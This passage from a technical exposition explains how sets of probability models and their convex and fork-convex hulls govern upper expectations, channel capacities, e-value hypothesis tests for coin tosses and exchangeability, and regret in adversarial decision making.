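which is minus the squared distance from P to q. It is zero if P is q and negative otherwise. The upper expectation over M is minus the squared distance from q to the nearest models in M, so it is zero exactly when q is in M or is a limit of models in M.

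The gamble for the fair coin pays 0.5 if the two tosses differ and −0.5 if they match. Under A or B its expected value is 0.5 × 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.68 = −0.18, which is minus the squared distance from that model to the fair coin, 0.3² + 0.3². The upper expectation over {A, B} is therefore −0.18, and because it is negative, the fair coin is not in the set. Over the interval, the upper expectation is zero. The gamble for the coin with a 0.37 chance of heads has upper expectation −0.0578 over {A, B} and zero over {0.2, 0.37, 0.8}, so two draws also distinguish these sets.

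This is consistent with the correspondence theorem, which applies to pairs of tosses as well as single ones. Upper expectations for pairs still determine only a hull, but every model of the form "q both times" is a corner of the set of all such models, because G_q has expected value zero under that model and a negative expected value under all the others. Taking the hull after forming the pairs therefore adds no new models of this form.

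Once two-draw upper expectations have recovered the set M, convexity no longer matters for many safety claims. These expectations settle whether every model in M has a given closed property, whatever the property's shape. One can check that G_q has a negative upper expectation for each q that lacks the property. That may mean checking infinitely many gambles, some with upper expectations very close to zero. For example, if a coin has a 0.49 chance of heads, the gamble for the fair coin has an expected value of only −0.0002.

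For properties that involve products of two probabilities, a few gambles are enough:

- The variance of a bet that pays 1 on heads is half the probability that two tosses differ, so a verifier who has the upper expectation for pairs can certify the limit of 0.2 that was out of reach with single tosses.
- Determinism requires the probability that two runs differ to be zero. The compiler that tosses a coin to decide which function call to evaluate first fails this test, and a compiler that always uses the same order passes.
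- To check independence in the example of the two medical experts, take two patients who come on separate days. The chance that the first patient is allergic and comes on a sunny day should equal the chance that the first is allergic and the second comes on a sunny day. Expert 1 puts both at 0.08 and expert 2 puts both at 0.48. If the even mixture of their opinions held afresh for each patient, the chances would be 0.28 and 0.25.

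A property that multiplies k probabilities needs k draws in the same way.

For an unlimited number of draws, a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s describes the hull completely. Suppose that the probability of a sequence of tosses, however long, depends only on how many heads it contains and not on their order. The theorem then implies that the tosses behave as if somebody had picked a coin at random, with fixed weights, and tossed it forever, and that only one set of weights fits. So the hull of "A throughout" and "B throughout" contains every weighting of the two coins and nothing else. In a long run under any of these mixtures, the share of heads settles near 0.2 or near 0.8, never near 0.5.

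Identifying the weights can take more than two draws. A bag with equal numbers of A and B coins gives the same probabilities for two or three tosses as a bag in which 18% of the coins have two heads, 18% have two tails and 64% are fair. The bags first differ on four tosses, where the chance of four heads is 0.2056 for the first bag and 0.22 for the second. Two draws distinguish the set "A or B" from the set "two-headed, two-tailed or fair", but they don't distinguish some mixtures of the first set from some mixtures of the second.

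### Storing one toss and reusing it

The loss occurs when someone computes the upper expectation for a single toss, discards the set of models and reuses the stored function for each later toss. For a gamble X on two tosses, this method first computes the upper expectation of X(x, y) over the second toss y for each possible first result x. These values form a gamble on the first toss, and the upper expectation of that gamble is the value assigned to X.

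This method gives 0.8 for the bet that the tosses differ. The bet becomes a bet on tails after heads and a bet on heads after tails, and both have upper expectation 0.8. The correct figure for a coin that stays the same is 0.32. Nothing in the stored function ties the second coin to the first, so the method allows for a different coin at the second toss, chosen based on the first result.

The calculation can only err on the side of caution, because it covers every case in which the coin stays the same, along with many others. If someone can swap the coins after each toss, there is no error. Avoiding the error for a coin that stays the same requires storing an upper expectation for all the tosses the payoff depends on, taken together, which can take a lot of storage and computation. For a model with a thousand outcomes, a gamble on two tosses needs a million payoffs, one for each pair of outcomes.

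### Learning which coin it is

The natural way to learn from data with a set of models is *element-by-element conditioning*, which conditions each model separately and keeps all the results. It never drops A or B, because both give every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability.

Suppose the coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The tosses are independent under each model, so the chance of heads on the next toss is still 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. The set of possible chances is therefore still {0.2, 0.8}, and it will be the same after a million tosses.

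Taking the hull before conditioning doesn't help, because the chance of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The hull contains every mixture of A and B, with any weight from 0 to 1 on A. Eight heads and two tails are 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely under B as under A, so conditioning on them divides each mixture's odds in favour of A by 4,096. A mixture that starts at even odds ends with a weight of 1/4,097 on A, but one that starts with a weight of 4,096/4,097 on A ends at even odds. Every final weight from 0 to 1 comes from some starting weight.

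Data can even widen the range. Before any toss, every mixture gives the event "the first two tosses differ" a probability of exactly 0.32. If the first toss lands heads, the tosses differ only if the second lands tails, which has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. If the first lands tails, the probability that they differ is 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. So whatever the first toss shows, the probability changes from exactly 0.32 to a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who studied this effect in the 1990s, call it *dilation*. The first toss is informative under every mixture that gives both coins some weight, but how to interpret it depends on the weights, which the set does not specify.

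Learning which coin it is requires comparing how well each model predicted the data, which element-by-element conditioning ignores. One rule keeps a model only if the data are at least a hundredth as probable under it as under the best model in the set. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio of B to A by 4 and each tail divides it by 4, so this rule discards A once there have been four more heads than tails, when the ratio is 256. After eight heads in ten tosses, only B remains, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.8. If the coin is A, the chance that heads will ever lead by four is only (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. Tests designed for accumulating data give similar guarantees for much larger sets of models.

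The hull matters again for this rule. Suppose the set contains every coin with a chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.8, and the same coin is tossed each time. After eight heads in ten tosses, the rule keeps every coin with a chance from about 0.33 to 0.8. This includes the fair coin, under which the data are about 15% as probable as under B. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it still keeps every coin with a chance above about 0.66, whereas someone who knew that the coin was A or B would have identified it long before. Taking the hull of the two whole-sequence models does little harm by contrast. After eight heads in ten tosses, the rule discards the mixtures with an initial weight on A above about 0.99, and the rest put the chance of heads on the next toss between about 0.785 and 0.8.

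The original belief, "A or B", doesn't determine the threshold of a hundredth, so it has to be chosen. One alternative is to forbid extreme weights from the start. If every mixture must give each coin a weight of at least 0.1, ordinary conditioning on the same ten tosses puts the chance of the next head above 0.798. But the 0.1 is also a choice. Neither method can work under dynamic uncertainty, because the coins used so far place no restriction on the next one.

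### A wire that may flip every bit

Information theorists have studied the difference between a fixed model and a changing one since the late 1950s. A communication channel W assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. Its *capacity* is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit with an error probability that shrinks to zero as messages get longer.

Suppose a wire either delivers every bit unchanged or flips every bit, and neither the sender nor the receiver knows which. If the wire never changes, the sender can begin each message with a 0. If it arrives as a 1, the receiver flips the remaining bits back. The first bit serves as a test, like using one action to gain information before acting on a plan. A block of 1,000 uses carries 999 bits of message, and the rate approaches 1 bit per use as blocks get longer, so the capacity is 1 bit per use. If the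 wire may change at each use, an opponent could toss a fair coin each time to decide whether to flip the bit. The output would then be independent of the input, so the capacity is 0.

Information theorists call the fixed case a *compound channel* and the changing case an *arbitrarily varying channel*. Loyka and Charalambous (2016), in *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity*, define them this way: the state of a compound channel stays constant for the entire transmission, while the other kind can vary from symbol to symbol. Both capacities are built from *mutual information*, written I(P; W), which is the average number of bits by which the output reduces uncertainty about the input when the sender uses inputs with frequencies P. For a memoryless compound channel with model set M, *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel* (2007) gives the standard formula:

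C_fixed = max over P of inf over W in M of I(P; W).

For an arbitrarily varying channel, on the assumption that the sender and receiver share random numbers that the opponent doesn't know, the capacity is

C_varying = max over P of min over W in the closed convex hull of M of I(P; W).

If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, both channels in M have a mutual information of 1 bit. The convex hull of M also contains their even mixture, which flips a bit with probability one half and has a mutual information of 0. An upper expectation for a single use is the same with or without the mixtures, so a designer who worked from it would conclude that the fixed wire is useless.

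The convexity test explains why the hull matters here. Mutual information is a convex function of the channel, so its value for a mixture is at most the weighted average of its values for the parts. An upper bound that holds for every channel in a set therefore holds for their mixtures too, but a lower bound may not. Reliable communication needs a lower bound, while secrecy needs an upper bound on what an eavesdropper can learn. *Capacity Results for Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (Bjelaković, Boche and Sommerfeld, 2012) uses this convexity to show that a mixture never leaks more than the worst of the original channels, and proves that an arbitrarily varying channel with an eavesdropper has the same secrecy capacity as its hull. For the message itself, the argument is the same as for swapped coins, since a code's error probability under a sequence of mixtures is a weighted average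 of its error probabilities under sequences of the original channels.

### A stray bit

The wire is an extreme case, and a milder one is more informative. Suppose that at each use the receiver gets the sender's bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise a stray bit from another source, and cannot tell which it got. In the fixed case the stray bit is always 0 or always 1, while in the varying case an opponent chooses it anew each time.

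| What the stray bit does | Capacity in bits per use |
|---|---|
| Never changes, and the sender knows its value | 0.322 |
| Never changes, and the sender doesn't know its value | 0.311 |
| May change, and the sender and receiver share secret random numbers | 0.189 |
| May change, and they share nothing | 0 |

If the stray bit is always 0, the sender does best to send 1 only 40% of the time, and if it is always 1, to send 0 only 40% of the time. A sender who doesn't know which it is has to compromise by sending 0 and 1 equally often, which loses about 0.01 bits per use. That is why the maximum over P comes first in the formula for the fixed case. The receiver can work out the stray bit from a few test uses, but the sender can't see the results unless the receiver's outputs are fed back. With feedback, the sender no longer needs to compromise. *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel* describes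 how this works for finitely many channels. Some test uses identify the channel with high probability, and the sender then uses a code designed for it. The tests take up a negligible share of a long message.

If the stray bit can vary, the hull contains the even mixture of the two channels, which flips the sender's bit with probability 1/4 and has capacity 0.189.

Without shared random numbers the capacity falls to zero, for a reason the hull does not capture. The opponent can pick a false message, encode it just as the sender would, and use it to supply the stray bits. The receiver then gets each symbol from one of two genuine-looking messages with equal chances, and can't tell which of them is the sender's. Channels on which this kind of imitation works are called *symmetrizable*. As Pereg and Steinberg (2019), in *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise*, recount, Rudolf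 Ahlswede proved that without shared randomness the capacity of an arbitrarily varying channel is either zero or the full value from the formula, and later work by Ericson and by Csiszár and Narayan showed that it is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable. (Pereg and Steinberg add that intermediate values are possible if the opponent has a limited budget for interference.)

An opponent who can choose any sequence of states does no more damage than one who picks a single mixture and keeps to it. Ahlswede explains this by shuffling. Start with a code that works for every fixed mixture, and let the sender and receiver use shared random numbers to transmit its symbols in a random order. The opponent doesn't know the order, so a sequence of stray bits with 30% ones affects the message much as independent random bits with a 30% chance of being one would. Bjelaković and colleagues show that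 if the code's error probability is at most γ for every mixture, then after shuffling it is at most 3(n + 1)^k γ for every sequence of states, where n is the length of the code and k is the number of states. For good codes γ shrinks exponentially in n, while the extra factor grows only polynomially, so the error probability still goes to zero. Shuffling makes order irrelevant, which is de Finetti's condition, and the bound is in effect a version of his result for finite sequences.

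So with shared random numbers, a channel that varies arbitrarily has the same capacity as a fixed, unknown channel from the hull. Wiese and Boche extend this to two senders who can exchange a limited amount of information before transmitting (*The Arbitrarily Varying Multiple-Access Channel with Conferencing Encoders*, 2011). Their formula for the achievable pairs of rates again ranges over all mixtures of the states.

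The convex hull need not limit a receiver who knows the channel's state at each use. If she learns after every bit whether the wire flipped it, she can undo the flip, and the wire carries 1 bit per use however often it changes. Because she observes the state as well as the output, she can distinguish a mixture of the two wires from a noisy wire. Loyka and Charalambous prove that when the receiver has full knowledge of the states, an arbitrarily varying channel has the same capacity as the corresponding compound channel.

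Loyka and Charalambous also warn that a training sequence may fail to identify a channel, even one that never changes, if the set of possible channels is too rich. With infinitely many possible channels, the error probability may also go to zero for each channel as messages get longer, even though no single length makes it small for all of them. With finitely many, the longest of the lengths required for each channel is enough for all.

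### Part fixed and part changing

Many real situations mix the two kinds of uncertainty. *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (Chaudhuri, Sangwan and colleagues, 2021) studies a channel that is in one of two states, unknown but fixed for the whole transmission. Each state has its own set of channels, and an opponent who knows the state can choose a new channel from that set at every use. For example, suppose a wire's polarity is fixed but unknown, and the opponent can add noise that flips each bit with a probability of up to 0.1. The overall chance of a flip then stays either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1 for the whole transmission.

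The capacity formula takes the convex hull of each state's set of channels separately and minimizes over the two hulls together. The worst channels here flip a bit with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the capacity is 0.531 bits per use. A single hull of all the channels would include one that flips a bit with probability 0.5, which would give a capacity of 0. A hull should therefore combine channels only if the channel can change from one to another between uses.

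Chaudhuri and colleagues also ask when the receiver can identify the fixed state as well as decode the message. She can't if the two hulls overlap, because the opponent can then produce the same channel in either state. Suppose one state allows flip probabilities from 0 to 0.2 and the other from 0.1 to 0.3. The opponent can keep the probability at 0.15 in both, so the receiver can't learn the state from any amount of data, though she can still decode messages at 0.119 bits per use. If she needs only to decode the message *or* name the state, the rate rises to 0.278, because only the channels in the overlap limit it.

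## What statistical tests can detect

Someone who knows that a coin is A or B can usually tell which after a few tosses. Finding out that the coin is neither is a different problem. Suppose the *null hypothesis*, the claim a statistician tries to refute, is that the coin's chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8, and the coin is actually fair. She wants a test that will probably reject the null hypothesis in this case but rarely rejects it when it is true. No such test exists for one toss, but one does for many tosses. Even with many tosses, some ways of combining the evidence can't detect that the null hypothesis is false.

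### Betting against a null hypothesis

An *e-variable* for a model set M is a gamble that never pays a negative amount and has an expected value of at most 1 under every model in M. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis that the true model is in M. By Markov's inequality, a test that rejects the null hypothesis whenever the payout is at least 20 rejects a true one at most 5% of the time. The textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) shows that a test with power against an alternative exists exactly when an e-variable with power against it does.

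X has an expected value of at most 1 under every model in M exactly when U_M(X) ≤ 1. So two null hypotheses with the same closed convex hull have the same e-variables. For example, every e-variable for {A, B} is also an e-variable for the interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

On one toss this is easy to see directly. Let the ticket pay h on heads and t on tails. It is an e-variable for {A, B} if

0.2h + 0.8t ≤ 1 and 0.8h + 0.2t ≤ 1.

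Averaging the two inequalities gives 0.5h + 0.5t ≤ 1, and the left-hand side is the ticket's expected value under a fair coin. So no e-variable has an expected value above 1 when the coin is fair. Other kinds of test have the same limitation, because a test that rejects with probability at most 5% under both A and B also rejects with probability at most 5% under their even mixture.

The same thing happens if the hypotheses are swapped. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the statistician wants a ticket whose expected value is above 1 under both A and B. Those two expected values average to the ticket's expected value under the fair coin, which is at most 1, so they can't both be above 1. The convex hulls of both sets therefore matter when a test has to work against every alternative in a set. Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the Existence of Powerful P-values and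 E-values for Composite Hypotheses*, prove that if each hypothesis is the convex hull of finitely many models and the two hulls don't overlap, some e-variable has a positive expected logarithm under every alternative. They use the logarithm because someone who reinvests her winnings multiplies her payouts together, and the product grows in the long run only if the expected logarithm is positive.

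### The effective null hypothesis

*The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2025) defines the *effective null hypothesis* as the set of all models P for which E_P(X) ≤ 1 for every e-variable X of the original null hypothesis. (The set also includes measures whose total probability is less than 1, which don't matter here.) Some e-variable has an expected value above 1 under a model Q exactly when Q is outside this set, so no e-variable can distinguish the models in the set from the null hypothesis.

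On a finite outcome space, the models in the effective null hypothesis are exactly those in the closed convex hull. For any model outside the hull, we can turn the separating gamble from the correspondence theorem into an e-variable by adding a constant and rescaling. For example, the separating gamble for the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads pays 0.1 on heads and −0.1 on tails. Adding 0.1 makes it pay 0.2 on heads and nothing on tails, with an upper expectation of 0.16 over {A, B}. Dividing by 0.16 gives an e-variable that pays 1.25 on heads and has expected value 1.125 under the 0.9 coin.

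Buying that ticket repeatedly is a poor strategy, because a single tail loses all the buyer's money. Larsson and colleagues call the e-variable with the highest expected logarithm the *numeraire*, and prove that one exists for any null hypothesis and any single alternative Q, with no further conditions. It is the probability of the data under Q divided by their probability under the member of the effective null hypothesis that is closest to Q in relative entropy. For the 0.9 coin the closest member is B, so the numeraire pays 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 on heads and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 on tails. For the fair coin the closest member is the fair coin itself, so the numeraire always pays 1.

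If the null hypothesis contains finitely many models, the effective null hypothesis adds only their mixtures, even when there are infinitely many outcomes. When there are infinitely many models and infinitely many outcomes, it can add much more, and Larsson and colleagues give two examples.

In the first example, the data consist of one number between 0 and 1, and the null hypothesis is that this number was fixed in advance at some unknown value. Each null model gives probability 1 to a single number. An e-variable can't exceed 1 at any number, since that number might be the fixed one. So every distribution on the interval belongs to the effective null hypothesis, including the uniform distribution, which gives every single number probability zero. Whether the uniform distribution is in the closed convex hull depends on what counts as a limit. If only the expectations of continuous functions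 have to converge, the equal-weight mixture of the fixed values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 converges to the uniform distribution as n grows. If the probability of every event has to converge, these mixtures don't converge to it, because the number is rational with probability 1 under every mixture and probability 0 under the uniform distribution.

The null hypothesis in the second example, the set of all finite mixtures of normal distributions, is already convex. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean, is not in this set, and its relative entropy from every mixture in the set is infinite. However, no e-variable gives evidence against it, because the densities of the mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the Cauchy density, which places the Cauchy distribution in the effective null hypothesis. When all the null models have densities relative to one common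 distribution, as here, the effective null hypothesis adds only limits of densities and measures with a total below 1 to the mixtures.

### One account or two

With two tosses of the same coin, the fair coin is no longer in the effective null hypothesis. A ticket that pays 3.125 if the tosses differ and nothing if they match has an expected value of 1 under both A and B, because the tosses differ with probability 0.32 under each. Under a fair coin, its expected value is 1.5625.

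Zhang and colleagues call an e-variable *exact* if it has expected value 1 under every null model. They prove that no exact e-variable has power if the alternative is a weighted sum of null models, where the weights may be negative. The 0.9 coin on one toss is such a sum, 7/6 of B minus 1/6 of A, so the ticket that detects it must lose money on average under A.

Statisticians often prefer to look at the data as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. A natural way to do this is to keep a betting account that starts at 1. Before each toss, the statistician chooses a bet that multiplies the account by h if the coin lands heads and by t if it lands tails. She can base h and t on the earlier tosses, but the bet must not favour her under any null model. The account is then a *supermartingale* under each null model, which means that its expected value after the next toss, given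 the tosses so far, is at most its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 under any null model.

For the null hypothesis "0.2 or 0.8", this method cannot reliably detect a fair coin. Each bet has to satisfy the two inequalities for a single toss, so its expected value is also at most 1 under a fair coin. The account is therefore a supermartingale under a fair coin, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

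The solution is to keep two accounts, one for each null model. The account against A multiplies by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on heads and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 on tails, which is a fair bet if the coin is A because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The account against B multiplies by 0.625 on heads and 2.5 on tails. At any time the statistician may claim only the smaller of the two balances. Each balance is the probability of the tosses under a fair coin divided by their probability under A or B, so the smaller balance is the fair-coin probability divided by the larger of the two null probabilities.

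| Heads in 100 tosses | Account against A | Account against B | Smaller balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 billion | 4.9 billion | 4.9 billion |
| 60 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 70 | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With 50 heads and 50 tails, each pair of one head and one tail multiplies both accounts by 2.5 × 0.625 = 1.5625, so both grow by a factor of 1.5625⁵⁰, or about 4.9 billion. Seven heads and seven tails are enough to bring both accounts above 20. With 70 heads, the data fit B better than they fit a fair coin, so the claim fails.

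The smaller balance is a valid measure of evidence. Write F(x), A(x) and B(x) for the probabilities of a sequence x of n tosses under the fair coin, coin A and coin B. If the coin is A, the expected value of the smaller balance is

Σ A(x) · F(x)/max(A(x), B(x)) ≤ Σ A(x) · F(x)/A(x) = Σ F(x) = 1.

The same argument works for B, and it still works if the statistician decides when to stop by looking at the data. If the coin is A, the account against A is fair at every toss, so its expected value when she stops is at most 1. The smaller balance never exceeds that account, so its expected value is also at most 1. A non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 under every null model and every stopping rule is an *e-process*. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, just as for a supermartingale.

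But the smaller balance is not itself a supermartingale. After one toss it is 0.625, whichever way the coin landed. If the coin is A and the first toss was heads, the second toss takes the smaller balance to 1.5625 with probability 0.8 and to about 0.39 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is then about 1.33, more than double the current balance. The smaller balance is still valid, because A rarely gives heads first and the balance had already fallen on the first toss. A single account can't use early losses to offset later expected gains, because each bet has to be fair on its own.

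Larsson and colleagues show that when the number of tosses is fixed in advance, dividing by the largest null likelihood is never better than using the numeraire and is usually worse. For our coin, the numeraire divides by the average of A(x) and B(x) instead of the larger one. The average is at least half the maximum, so the gain is at most a factor of two. With 50 heads in 100 tosses there is no gain, because A(x) and B(x) are equal.

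The numeraire also stops being valid if the statistician chooses when to stop. For two tosses it pays 0.25/0.16 = 1.5625 if they differ and 0.25/0.34, or about 0.735, if they match, and for one toss it pays 1. Suppose she stops after the first toss if it lands tails and otherwise tosses once more. If the coin is A, her expected payout is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 1.5625 + 0.2 × 0.735) ≈ 1.08,

which is above 1. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, warn about this in general. Averaging over the null models makes the denominator too small for someone who may stop at any time, while taking their maximum is safe.

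### Switching models midway

The single account fails because of a property that Ramdas and colleagues call *fork-convexity*, a term they take from Gordan Žitković. A fork-convex combination of two models of a whole sequence follows the first model up to some step. Then, depending on the outcomes so far, it continues with the first model, switches to the second, or chooses between them at random. A set of models is fork-convex if it contains all such combinations of its members. Making the random choice before the first step gives an ordinary mixture, so every fork-convex set is convex.

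The *fork-convex hull* of a set is the smallest fork-convex set that contains it. For "A throughout" and "B throughout", the hull together with its limits contains every model in which each toss, given the earlier ones, has a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. One of these models is a fair coin tossed forever, which is not in the ordinary convex hull of "A throughout" and "B throughout".

Ramdas and colleagues prove that if a process is a non-negative supermartingale under every model in a set, it is also one under every model in the set's closed fork-convex hull. This holds because the supermartingale condition applies to one step at a time. At each step, a fork-convex combination behaves like one of the original models or a mixture of them, and mixing preserves an upper bound on an expected value. In effect, someone with a single account is using the stored upper expectation for one toss,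 which allows for a new coin every time.

They also show that a single account is enough if the null hypothesis is fork-convex, because for every e-process there is then a supermartingale that is at least as large at every step. This is the case of dynamic uncertainty, where somebody may change the coin between tosses. In general, an e-process is bounded by some supermartingale under the null hypothesis only if it is also valid for the whole closed fork-convex hull. The smaller of the two balances is not valid for the hull, since it grows when the coin is fair.

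A statistician with one account can recover some power by looking at the data less often. Suppose she groups the tosses into pairs and multiplies her account after each pair by the two-toss numeraire, which is 1.5625 if the tosses differ and about 0.735 if they match. Each pair is a fair bet under both A and B, so the account is a supermartingale from one pair to the next. Under a fair coin about half the pairs differ, and if exactly 25 of 50 pairs do, the account ends at about 32. That is enough to reject the null hypothesis, but far less than the 4.9 billion that two accounts give for 50 heads in 100 tosses. The test is valid only if she never decides whether to finish a pair after seeing its first toss. Zhang and colleagues explain more generally how discarding information in this way can make tests possible that are impossible with the full data.

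### Does the order of the tosses matter?

Ramdas and colleagues test whether a sequence of coin tosses is *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of any run of outcomes doesn't depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, the exchangeable models are the mixtures of models in which a single coin is tossed forever. Any e-process that is valid for every single coin is also valid for these mixtures, so the test need only consider the null hypothesis that the same coin is tossed every time, whatever its chance of heads. No test can distinguish one unknown coin from a coin drawn at random, since either way the statistician sees the tosses of only one coin.

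Here a single account can never rise above its starting value, whatever the data are. After any earlier tosses, each bet must have an expected value of at most 1 whatever the chance of heads is. If the coin almost always lands heads, the expected value is close to h, the payoff on heads, so h can't exceed 1. In the same way, t, the payoff on tails, can't exceed 1. Ramdas and colleagues derive the account's limit from their theorem by showing that the closed fork-convex hull of this null hypothesis contains every possible model of a sequence of heads and tails.

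Even an e-process can't detect every departure from exchangeability. If the first toss uses one coin and all the others use a coin with a different bias, the sequence is not exchangeable, but one toss gives too little information to detect this. So Ramdas and colleagues look for power against *Markov* sequences, in which the chance of heads depends on the previous outcome.

The method used for the fair coin also applies to an alternative with no unknowns, such as strict alternation between tails and heads. The e-process is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by the largest probability that any single coin gives them. If the data do alternate, their probability under the alternative is 1. After an even number t of tosses, the best-fitting coin is fair and gives them probability 1/2ᵗ, so the e-process equals 2ᵗ.

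A general Markov alternative has two unknowns, the chance of heads after heads and the chance of heads after tails. Ramdas and colleagues average the likelihood over all values of both, with fixed weights that make the average easy to calculate. The e-process is

R = (average likelihood over Markov models) / (largest likelihood over single coins).

The numerator can be an average of likelihoods, because the ratio of that average to any single coin's likelihood is still a fair betting account. Using the largest likelihood instead would let the statistician choose her bets after seeing the results, so the account would no longer be fair.

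Averaging makes R smaller than the ratio of the best Markov likelihood to the best single-coin likelihood, but only by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of tosses. If the long-run share of heads after heads differs from the share after tails, that ratio grows exponentially and soon outweighs this factor. For example, if each outcome repeats the previous one 90% of the time, the paper's formula for the growth rate implies that R eventually increases by a factor of about 1.44 per toss.

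The test can miss dependence on outcomes before the most recent one. In the repeating pattern of two tails and two heads, heads comes up half the time after heads and half the time after tails, so R goes to zero even though the last two outcomes completely determine the next one. The remedy is to include alternatives with longer memories and take a weighted average of the resulting e-processes, which is again an e-process.

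In simulations, R behaved as the theory predicts. With a single coin it shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of tosses, and with Markov data its logarithm soon grew linearly. Ramdas and colleagues then tried a case they had not designed the test for, with 5,000 tosses of a coin that has a 0.1 chance of heads followed by 5,000 tosses of one with a 0.4 chance. R fell during the first half and then rose above 10²⁰, even though all the tosses are independent and the test is meant to detect dependence on the previous outcome. It rose because heads mostly come from the second half, so a head makes it more likely that the next toss belongs to that half too. Over the whole sequence, about 34% of heads are followed by another head, compared with 22% of tails.

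If the second coin had stayed in use, R would eventually have fallen back to zero, because a single coin would describe an ever larger share of the data. The statistician can't report the highest value R has reached, since that isn't an e-process. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula that converts the highest value into a smaller, valid one. It turns a peak of 10²⁰ into about 3 × 10¹⁶, and the converted value never goes down.

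They also applied R to daily rainfall in North London over 4,404 days from 2007 to 2019, 59% of which had some rain. R grew large enough to reject, with great confidence, the hypothesis that the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter.

Vladimir Vovk had found another way to test exchangeability, which uses a single account and discards information, as the pairing of tosses does. His method converts each new observation into a p-value that measures how unusual it looks beside the earlier ones. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent, and one can bet against them step by step and win when exchangeability fails. But the test is guaranteed to be valid only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone, whereas R remains valid under any stopping rule, including one that uses the raw data.

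## Learning to act when the hypotheses are kept apart

A statistician testing a coin only has to decide which coin it is, but a gambler also wants to win while she finds out. Suppose she bets on heads or tails before each toss and wins 1 when she is right. If the coin is A or B and never changes, she can bet on whichever side has come up more often so far, and pick at random when the two are level. The better side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, so each bet on the wrong side lowers her expected winnings by 0.6. She makes about 1.4 such bets on average, however long the game lasts, so she can expect to win about 0.83 less in total than someone who knew the coin.

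Suppose an opponent picks coin A or B at random before every toss. Whatever the bettor does, she wins half her bets on average. But one side will have been the better bet in more rounds than the other, and always betting on that side would have earned her about 0.24√T more over T rounds, or about 24 more over 10,000 rounds.

Both shortfalls are instances of *regret*, the payoff that a learner misses compared with a stated benchmark. Here the benchmark is the best single decision in hindsight. If f_t(π) is the expected reward of decision π under the model that holds in round t, and the learner chooses π_t, then

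regret = max over π of Σ [f_t(π) − f_t(π_t)], summed over all rounds t.

If the model never changes, the best decision in hindsight is simply the best one for that model.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The coin game is an example of a general result. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, prove that when an opponent can change the model in every round, the achievable regret depends on the convex hull of the model set. When the model is fixed but unknown, the regret depends on the set itself.

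A model in their setting gives, for each decision, a distribution over the reward and whatever else the learner observes. They measure how far apart two distributions P and Q are by the squared Hellinger distance, D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))², summed over all results z. For a model set M, an estimate Q and a number γ > 0, the *decision-estimation coefficient* is

dec_γ(M, Q) = min over p, max over P in M, of E[f_P(π_P) − f_P(π) − γD²(P(π), Q(π))],

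where the learner draws her decision π from the distribution p, and π_P is the best decision under P. The learner has an estimate Q and chooses how to randomize, and then an adversary picks the true model P. She pays the regret of her decision, less a credit for how clearly its results would show that her estimate is wrong. The coefficient of the whole set, dec_γ(M), is the largest value over all estimates Q in M. It is small if the learner can always choose so that a large loss would also be very informative.

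For the set {A, B}, suppose her estimate is A, so she bets on tails. If the coin is B, she loses 0.6, and the squared distance between the coins is 0.4. Once γ is at least 1.5, the credit of 0.4γ covers the loss and the coefficient is zero. In the hull, her estimate could be the fair coin when the true chance of heads is 0.5 + δ. A random bet then loses δ on average, while the squared distance is only about δ². The difference δ − γδ² can be as large as 1/(4γ), which is positive for every γ.

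Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against any adversary, including one who reacts to the learner's past decisions, is with high probability at most a constant times

dec_γ(hull of M) · T + γ log(number of decisions),

for the best choice of γ. In the coin game with swaps, the first term is about T/(4γ), and balancing the two terms gives regret proportional to √T. For a fixed model, work that Foster published with other colleagues in 2021 gives a bound of the same form without the hull, provided that the learner can keep her estimates inside M. (If she can't, the estimates range over the hull, but the true model still ranges only over M.) For the fixed coin, γ can stay near 1.5 however many rounds there are, which is why regret doesn't grow with √T.

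The matching lower bound uses an adversary who draws a model from M at random each round, always with the same weights, so the learner in effect faces a single unknown model from the hull. Foster and colleagues find it more surprising that an adversary who plans and reacts can't do substantially more damage. The lower bound leaves some gaps, since it uses a localized version of the coefficient and applies to algorithms whose regret rarely far exceeds its typical size. A coarser result needs no such condition. If there are finitely many decisions, and some model in M makes them all equally good, then some algorithm keeps regret below a power of T with exponent less than 1 exactly when the hull's coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of 1/γ.

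### Bandits and hidden machines

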